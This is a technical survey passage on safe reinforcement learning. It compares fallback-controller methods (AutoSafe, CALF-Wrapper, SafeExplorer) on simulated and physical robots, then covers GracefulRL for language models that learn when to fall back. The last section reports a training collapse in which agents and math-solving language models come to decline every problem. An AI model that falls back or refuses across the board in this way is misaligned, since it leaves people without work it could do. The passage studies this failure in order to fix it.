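The agent learns the sharpness p, between 1 and 25, along with its policy. Halfway to the boundary, the safe action's weight λ is 38% for p = 1 and almost 0 for p = 25, so a high p makes the switch to the safe controller almost abrupt. Errors in the value estimate can affect p and so delay the intervention, but λ is always 1 at the boundary, whatever the agent has learned.

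### AutoSafe in simulation

The tests covered four simulated systems: a cart-pole, a patient's blood glucose, a quadrotor and a walking four-legged robot. Cao and colleagues designed linear safe controllers from simplified models. They compared AutoSafe with seven other methods and ran each method five times. The table gives the average return, with the number of safety violations in brackets. SAC is a standard deep-learning algorithm without a default policy.

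| Task | SAC | Abrupt switching | Method of Tian and colleagues | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 479 (74) | 385 (0) | 474 (40) | 478 (0) |
| Glucose | −155 (24) | −124 (0) | −384 (0) | −131 (0) |
| Quadrotor | 0.6 (2,437) | 17.5 (50) | 89 (47,150) | 741 (0) |
| Four-legged robot | 602 (1,896) | 1,881 (0.2) | 477 (961) | 2,015 (0) |

Only AutoSafe avoided violations in all four tasks. Its advantage in return was largest for the quadrotor. For the four-legged robot, its lead over abrupt switching was small compared with the variation between runs, and for glucose it did slightly worse. The glucose limits were 10 and 1,000 mg/dL, far wider than any range safe for a patient, so staying within them is little evidence of safety.

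The method of Tian and colleagues learns a weight for each state by maximising the estimated return. In their own tests on four tasks, it had no failures in the first 100 training episodes, whereas SAC averaged between 19 and 99. Their controller was more sophisticated, planning ahead with a model and explicit safety limits. Cao and colleagues report that violations rose sharply as the learned weight fell. Any weight that depends on the value estimate could plausibly have this weakness, but it did not affect every run. On the cart-pole, violations averaged 39.8 over five runs with a standard deviation of 89.0, which is possible only if one run had nearly all of them.

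AutoSafe has a safety threshold that determines how early the controller takes over completely. At 0 it does so only at the edge of the region where it should be able to recover, and at 1 it is always in control. Varying the threshold gives a direct view of the trade-off:

| Threshold | Cart-pole | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 478 (0) | 498 (1.0) | 3,485 (1.0) |
| 0.25 | 477 (0) | 564 (0.2) | 2,550 (0.6) |
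| 0.5 | 475 (0) | 741 (0) | 2,015 (0) |
| 0.75 | 469 (0) | 694 (0) | 1,479 (0) |
| 1 | 304 (0) | 10 (0) | 1,417 (0) |

The results in the main comparison match those obtained with a threshold of 0.5 for the quadrotor and the four-legged robot and 0 for the other two tasks. For the four-legged robot, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 prevented one violation per run but reduced the return by 42%. For the quadrotor, the same change prevented one violation and raised the return by about half. The violations at a threshold of 0 also show that the recovery guarantee is imperfect, because it comes from a linear model of a nonlinear system.

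### What the controller has to get right

A controller that performs poorly on its own can still be a good default. On the quadrotor task, the safe controller alone scored 10 and SAC alone 0.6, but AutoSafe scored 741. The one-step default loss helps to explain this. A controller that steers towards a fixed point away from the target earns almost no reward if it runs permanently, but a brief correction in that direction loses little reward, and the agent can make up for it afterwards. Designers should therefore judge a controller by the accidents it prevents and the reward lost during short interventions, more than by its own score.

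The controller's goal need not match the task exactly. In one cart-pole experiment, Cao and colleagues used a safe controller that steered towards the centre of the track, while the agent had to balance the pole up to 0.2 metres from the centre. Learning stalled under abrupt switching. AutoSafe handled the mismatch by learning a higher p, which reduced the controller's weight inside the safe region.

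Model errors matter most when they make the controller unsafe. Cheng and colleagues' cart-pole controller was useful despite errors of about 60% in mass and length. In a simulation of glucose control, Tian and colleagues varied two patient parameters that determine how quickly insulin and its effects fade. Failures occurred only when both were at most three-eighths of the values the controller assumed, so that insulin acted for much longer than the controller predicted. All of these failures came from the controller, so a heavy weight on the default offers no protection in such cases.

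Ye and colleagues randomly reversed some of the default policy's suggested actions in simulated robot tasks. Their agent still performed well when 20% were reversed but struggled at 50%. Cheng and colleagues do not determine how bad a controller can be before it stops helping.

### A physical cart-pole

Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe on a real cart-pole. A Raspberry Pi, a small computer, chose an action 50 times per second, while a remote workstation periodically sent it updated policy parameters. In three training runs, the system operated safely and its performance improved. The average λ fell over time, so the agent relied less on the safe controller.

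The trial shows that AutoSafe can work despite real friction, sensor noise and delays, with a controller based on a simplified model and 20 milliseconds per decision. It does not show that averaging made the cart-pole safer or faster to learn, because Cao and colleagues report no hardware comparisons with SAC, abrupt switching or a constant weight. Three runs are also too few to measure reliability. Even if 63% of runs ended in failure, three in a row would succeed about 5% of the time.

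A cart-pole is also an unusually favourable system. Its state is just four numbers, its equations are well known, and a designer can calculate in advance where the controller should be able to recover. The quadrotor has twelve state variables, and AutoSafe has controlled it only in simulation, where a threshold of 0 still allowed an average of one violation per run.

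## Experiments that switch to a fallback in chosen states

A switching rule gives the default full control in some states and none in the others. Control engineers have long used such rules. In the Simplex architecture, associated with Lui Sha, an unverified high-performance controller runs the machine most of the time, and a simpler, certified controller takes over when a monitor predicts that the machine will become unsafe. Cao and colleagues describe the general pattern as a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback policy, and a rule that executes the learned action only while the margin stays above a set minimum.

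The exact formula for the agent's loss counts L(s) in states where the fallback acts and G(s), the shortfall of the learned action, in all others. A monitor is useful if it switches to the fallback in states where the learned policy's mistakes cause more loss than the fallback's. Abrupt switches also make learning harder, because the agent learns little from steps on which its own action had no effect. AutoSafe avoids this by phasing its controller in gradually.

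### A rule based on progress

Most monitors look for danger. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, use one that looks for progress. They start with a fallback controller that provably reaches a goal region and stays there, though perhaps slowly or wastefully. Their method, CALF-Wrapper, combines it with a policy that has already finished training and with that policy's value estimate. Nothing changes during operation except which of the two policies acts:

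1. At the start, the wrapper records the estimated value of the starting state.
2. At each step, it compares the current estimate with the record. If the estimate is higher by at least a margin ν, the learned policy acts and the estimate becomes the new record.
3. If not, the learned policy still acts with probability pλ^t. This starts at p, which can be as high as 1, and shrinks with the number of steps t because λ is below 1. The record stays as it was.
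4. Otherwise the fallback acts. It also always acts inside the goal region.

In the following example the margin is 1 and there are no random admissions.

| Step | Estimated value | Value needed | Who acts | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.0 | −9.0 | Fallback | −10.0 |
| 1 | −8.7 | −9.0 | Learned policy | −8.7 |
| 2 | −9.2 | −7.7 | Fallback | −8.7 |
| 3 | −7.9 | −7.7 | Fallback | −8.7 |
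| 4 | −7.6 | −7.7 | Learned policy | −7.6 |

At step 3 the estimate is the highest so far, but it beats the record by less than the margin, so it changes nothing.

### Why the guarantee does not need an accurate estimate

Suppose the estimate has an upper limit. The learned policy can then act under step 2 only a limited number of times, because the record rises by at least ν each time. In the example, where the upper limit is 0, it can do so at most ten times. The random admissions also stop eventually with probability 1, because their expected number is at most p/(1−λ), which is finite. After both have stopped, the fallback acts at every step, and the system reaches the goal because the fallback does.

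The argument does not depend on the accuracy of the estimate. A designer can enforce the upper limit by capping the estimate. For example, when all rewards are zero or negative, no true value exceeds 0, so capping the estimate at 0 removes only errors.

The proof does need a fallback that reaches the goal from every state, including any state the learned policy may have led to. The racing controller of Cramer and colleagues would not qualify, because it could not recover from difficult states that a faster policy had put the cars in. If the fallback reaches the goal only with probability 1−ε, the combination is also guaranteed to reach it with probability 1−ε.

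The guarantee also covers only what happens eventually. Malaniya and colleagues set ν to the difference between the highest and lowest rewards inside the goal region, which is 0.0155 for their pendulum task. If the estimate starts at −300, the learned policy may act about 19,000 times under step 2, but an episode lasts only 200 steps. The proof therefore cannot explain success within an episode. Any rule that lets the learned policy act only finitely often would preserve the fallback's guarantee, whatever the monitor measures, so the purpose of the value estimate is to improve the reward.

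### Four simulated tasks

Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on four tasks: swinging up and balancing a pendulum, swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, steering an underwater vehicle around a contaminated zone to an opening at the surface, and driving a robot to a goal with the option of catching a moving treasure on the way. The table gives average returns over 100 episodes for well-trained policies, with the percentage of episodes that ended in the goal region in brackets. "Cautious" means no random admissions, and "guarded" adds them on an average of 10% of steps.

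| Task | Fallback alone | Learned policy alone | Cautious wrapper | Guarded wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 (100) | −341 (77) | −215 (100) | −203 (100) |
| Pole on a cart | −763 (100) | −625 (92) | −665 (100) | −481 (100) |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 (100) | −539 (100) | −560 (100) | −498 (100) |

In the treasure task, the fallback alone averaged −30, the cautious wrapper 23 and the guarded wrapper 33, and all three always reached the goal. The learned policy alone earned significantly more than the cautious wrapper, but its average did not differ significantly from the guarded wrapper's.

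On the pendulum and the underwater vehicle, the guarded wrapper significantly outperformed both the learned policy and the fallback. This is possible for the same reason that switching between two poor policies came close to the optimum in the cliff task with one dangerous square. The fallback chose the action in 83 to 85% of steps in the three tasks of the table and in 56% of steps in the treasure task, so the learned policy raised the return considerably by acting in a minority of well-timed steps.

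In the treasure task, raising the target share of random admissions for the learned policy from 35% to 70% left the return at about 34 but cut the share of episodes that ended in the goal from 100% to 6%. At 70%, the learned policy still had a 47% chance of acting at the end of the 1,000-step episode. The low success rate does not contradict the proof, because the fallback would have taken over permanently at some later time.

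With poorly trained policies, the cautious and guarded wrappers still reached the goal in every episode, but they often earned much less reward than the fallback alone. The guarantee covers only where the system ends up, so it doesn't limit how much reward is lost on the way. On the underwater vehicle, the fallback alone scored −660, the cautious wrapper −1,148 and the guarded wrapper −1,889. Across the four tasks and six settings, the wrapper did significantly worse than the fallback alone in 15 of 24 comparisons and significantly better in only one.

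### Adding noise to the value estimate

Malaniya and colleagues also deliberately varied the value error and measured the effect on the return, which none of the experiments described earlier did. At every step they added normally distributed noise to the value estimate, with a standard deviation of 0, 2, 20 or 200 times the margin ν. They used the cautious wrapper so that the estimate alone determined when the learned policy acted, and they ran the same 100 starting conditions at every noise level.

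The system reached the goal in every episode at all noise levels. The return changed little with noise up to 20ν, but fell sharply at 200ν in two of the tasks.

| Task | Standard deviation at 200ν | Return without noise | Return at 200ν | Fallback alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.1 | −215 | Nearly unchanged | −373 |
| Pole on a cart | 10.2 | −665 | Nearly unchanged | −763 |
| Underwater vehicle | 8.0 | −560 | −658 | −660 |
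| Treasure robot | 10.0 | 23 | −22 | −30 |

In the two cases where the return fell, noise removed most of the learned policy's gain over the fallback (98% for the underwater vehicle and 85% for the treasure robot), but neither return fell below the fallback's. The fallback also generally acted on a larger share of steps as the noise increased.

The record in step 2 probably explains this pattern. When noise pushes an estimate up, the inflated value becomes the record, and later estimates have to exceed it. If the estimates were pure noise, the k-th one would be the highest so far with probability 1/k. Over 1,000 steps, that gives six or seven new records on average after the first value, so the learned policy would act at most about that often. Overestimates lead a greedy agent to take the overrated action, whereas here an overestimate in one step keeps the learned policy from acting in later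 ones.

The margins are so small that a noise level of 200 times the margin is only about 1.5% of the average return in the first three tasks. This comparison is rough because the estimate discounts later rewards. At that noise level, the underwater vehicle lost nearly all of its advantage. The wrapper's return is thus fairly sensitive to random errors in the estimate, but whether it reaches the goal is not.

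The test also covers only noise drawn afresh at every step, which averages out, whereas a neural network tends to make the same mistake every time it meets the same state. The test did not include an estimate that rises steadily as the system drifts away from the goal, which would keep giving control to the learned policy. The noise also did not affect the learned policy's actions, because that policy was already fixed. The experiment therefore measures how errors affect the switch, whereas δ in Theorem 4 measures errors that affect the choice of action.

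### SafeExplorer: learning while a recovery controller stands by

CALF-Wrapper works with a policy that is already trained. SafeExplorer, a method for legged robots by Daneshmand and colleagues, uses a fallback during training to limit falls. The fallback is a recovery controller that takes over outside a safe region, which grows as training continues.

The agent learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that runs the current policy for a while and then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely. If PPO treats the recovery controller's actions as the agent's own, it adjusts the policy based on choices the agent never made. The usual correction weights each action by its probability under the agent's policy divided by its probability under the controller. But a controller that always outputs the same action in a given state has no probability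 density to divide by.

SafeExplorer instead masks the recovery steps, leaving them out when it adjusts the policy. These steps still affect the update, because the agent's earlier actions get credit or blame for everything that followed. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that masking gives an unbiased estimate of how the combined system's return changes with the agent's policy. The probability of a run is a product of factors, one for each action and each transition. Only the factors for the agent's actions depend on its policy, so the others contribute zero to the derivative of the log-probability.

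This is the surrogate decision process in another form, with the recovery controller as part of the environment. This also means an algorithm could store the action the agent proposed on a recovery step, as Shani and colleagues did in their Surrogate method. That action did not affect what happened next, so including it adds noise to the adjustment but no bias on average.

### Training falls on three robots

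The table gives the average number of falls over ten training runs on three simulated robots. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a plane, Ant has four legs, and Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot. The last column also includes falls that occurred while the recovery controller was learning.

| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including the controller's training |
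|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

SafeExplorer matched or exceeded PPO's final reward on all three. On Ant it scored 2,698, while PPO scored 259 and never learned the task.

The last column matters to anyone who has to build the controller first. The Ant controller fell 17,723 times during its own training, about 20 times as often as the agent it later protected. A designer can train the controller in a simulator or a padded rig and reuse it. If 40 training runs share the same controller, the overall reductions rise to factors of 200, 29 and 18.

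Masking alone did not produce these results. On Ant, a version that treated the controller's actions as the agent's own fell 4,505 times, while a version with masking and no other changes fell about 50,000 times, more than PPO. Masking removes the bias, but it also prevents the agent from learning how to act outside the safe region. The full method therefore calculates the values of recovery states from the value of the state where the robot re-enters the safe region, and it trains the agent to imitate the controller's actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded. The Ant results depended on this selective imitation. Daneshmand and colleagues found that no version without it reached their target reward in more than two of ten runs.

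Constrained policy optimization can also reduce falls without a fallback, by training a single policy under a limit on the expected number of falls. It fell 17 times on HalfCheetah and 838 times on Ant, about as often as SafeExplorer. But it earned less than half as much reward as SafeExplorer on Ant, and on Go1 it fell more often than PPO.

### The return with and without recovery

Daneshmand and colleagues bound the effect of losing the recovery controller by 2r_max β/(1−γ)², where β is the discounted share of time that the learned policy alone would spend outside the safe region. The bound follows from the identity behind Proposition 3. Inside the safe region, the system acts the same with or without the controller, so those steps add nothing to the difference in value. Outside it, each step can change the value by at most 2r_max/(1−γ), and summing over the steps contributes another factor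 of 1/(1−γ).

To check the bound, they switched the controller off at the end of training, measured β directly and compared returns. On Ant, the agent had almost stopped leaving the region. The bound was 48 and the measured difference in return was about 9, out of roughly 2,900. On Go1, the agent was outside the region 3.2% of the time. The bound was 6,400 and the measured difference was 585, about 11% of the return. The bound could not be tested on HalfCheetah, because by the end of training its safe region included every state except falls.

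Removing the default made Go1 perform worse, even though Proposition 3 guarantees that removing it never hurts an exact α-optimal policy. The proposition doesn't apply here because it requires α to be less than 1, and α(s) is exactly 1 outside the safe region. The learned policy's choices there have no effect during training, so every choice is equally good and the agent isn't prepared to act without the default. Imitating successful recoveries partly makes up for this. Leaving the agent in control on even a few of those steps would give it some reason to learn what to do there.

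### What a poor recovery controller costs

Daneshmand and colleagues tried the method on a fourth robot, Walker2D, which has two legs and falls easily. They kept the switching rule fixed and varied only the recovery controller. To grade each controller beforehand, they collected 200 states from which the robot would nearly always fall without help, and counted how many of these falls the controller prevented.

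| Recovery controller | Falls during training | Final training reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 37,954 | 848 |
| Prevents 97% of falls | 9,634 | 636 |
| Prevents 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Prevents 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The best controller reduced falls by a factor of about four but lowered the reward by a quarter. The two weaker controllers roughly tripled the number of falls, and the agents using them hardly learned to walk.

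The controller that prevents 72% of otherwise near-certain falls still led to more falls overall than PPO, and a rough calculation helps to explain why. A robot whose controller succeeds 72% of the time leaves the safe region an average of 1/0.28, or 3.6, times per fall. At 97%, it leaves 33 times per fall. Over the 8 million training steps, the robot with the 72% controller fell once every 67 steps and the one with the 97% controller once every 830, which implies that both left the safe region about every 19 to 25 steps. With PPO, the robot fell only once every 211 steps on average, because it gradually learned to walk. If a robot leaves the safe region every 19 to 25 steps, its controller has to succeed roughly 90% of the time just to match PPO.

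That threshold depends on the robot. The method worked well on Ant even though 8.7% of recoveries failed, because the agent learned to stay inside the region and eventually needed no recoveries. Daneshmand and colleagues describe the effect on Walker2D as a cliff, because the two weaker controllers did equally badly. But there were only three controllers, and the weakest had a standard deviation of about 62,000 falls, so the data would also fit a steady decline.

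In the exact loss formula, a poor controller has a large L(s) in the states where α(s) is 1, so the agent incurs the full loss every time. The increase in falls was much smaller when the controller rarely acted. With an earlier measure of distance from upright, the controller that prevented 58% of falls seldom took over and led to only 1.1 to 1.45 times as many falls as PPO.

With that earlier measure, the controller that prevented 97% of falls in other runs reduced the total by only 7 to 13%. When the robot's body sank towards the ground, the measured distance never exceeded about 0.55, and the boundary of the safe region soon moved beyond that. In the runs with the earlier measure, 61% of the falls happened in episodes where the controller never took over.

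The best combination left the robot dependent on its controller. With the controller switched off, the robot's reward dropped from 636 to 260, far below PPO's 861 in the same kind of test. For this robot, the designer would have to keep the controller permanently and accept the lower reward. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a controller on states close to a fall before using it for training. This test takes little effort and predicted these results better than the controller's training score did.

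### Language models that learn when to give up

In the experiments above, the designer fixes the switching rule. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model learns it. A fallback may be the answer "I don't know", a step that restores a database to its previous state, or a request to hand the task to another model. The reward is 1 for success, c for falling back and 0 for an error, where c is between 0 and 1. The expected reward is p_S + c p_F, where p_S and p_F are the probabilities of success and fallback.

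With standard training algorithms, this simple scheme often failed. The clearest results come from a maze where an agent controlled by a small neural network could try to reach a goal within 50 steps or walk to a nearby safe square. With c = 0.1, the agent almost never fell back. With c = 0.2, it kept solving some mazes but soon stopped improving. At every tested value from 0.3 up, it went to the safe square every time. Language models trained on mathematics problems could likewise end up declining every problem.

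This looks like the all-or-nothing choice that follows from Theorem 4 when the error is fixed, and the reward does have the same structure. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability q and the agent falls back with probability φ. The expected reward is

(1−φ)q + φc = q + φ(c − q)

For a fixed q, this is linear in φ, so the agent should always fall back if c > q and never if c < q.

However, the straight line does not fully explain the collapse. It applies to each maze separately, so an agent that can tell hard mazes from easy ones should use the fallback in the hard ones and attempt the rest. More importantly, q is not fixed, because the agent can get better at solving mazes. Every maze in the test had a solution, so a skilled agent could have earned close to 1 per maze, while one that always fell back with c = 0.4 earned 0.4.

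Arora and colleagues attribute the failure to vanishing gradients. They prove that when one outcome becomes nearly certain, the training adjustment shrinks in proportion to the total probability of all other outcomes. An agent that falls back 99% of the time rarely makes an attempt, so it gets very little feedback that could change its behaviour.

The two explanations fit together, although this is an inference that the paper does not make. Early in training, attempts seldom succeed. If the success rate q is below the fallback reward c, the straight-line reward pushes the agent towards falling back. The agent then practises less, and the vanishing gradient keeps it from recovering when a better policy exists. One observation in the paper supports this: the standard algorithm could learn a useful policy when the fallback reward was lower than the agent's current success rate.

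Their remedy, called GracefulRL, replaces the expected reward with

(1−c) log p_S + c log(1−p_E)

where p_E is the probability of an error. The first term falls without limit as success becomes impossible, so always falling back is never the best choice. For a fixed q below c, setting the derivative to zero gives the best probability of making an attempt:

(1−c)/(1−q)

If q is at least c, the agent should always try. The threshold is the same as before, but below it the agent still makes some attempts. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.1, for example, it tries 22% of the time and makes an error 20% of the time. Its expected reward under the original scheme is 0.64, less than the 0.8 it would get by always falling back. Under the new objective, the agent gives up some reward at its current level of skill so that it can keep learning.

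Arora and colleagues then trained language models with several levels of caution, each with its own value of c and a matching instruction in the prompt. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must have declined to answer at least 73% of the time, mostly in place of wrong answers. In the game Minesweeper, where a wrong move cannot be undone, training with a fallback reduced errors and increased the success rate.

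GracefulRL also gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than models that give a confidence level with each answer and withhold the answer if that level is below a chosen threshold. In both methods, though, the network that solves the problem also decides when to fall back. If it is wrongly confident in an answer, nothing triggers the fallback, because neither method includes a separate monitor that could overrule it.
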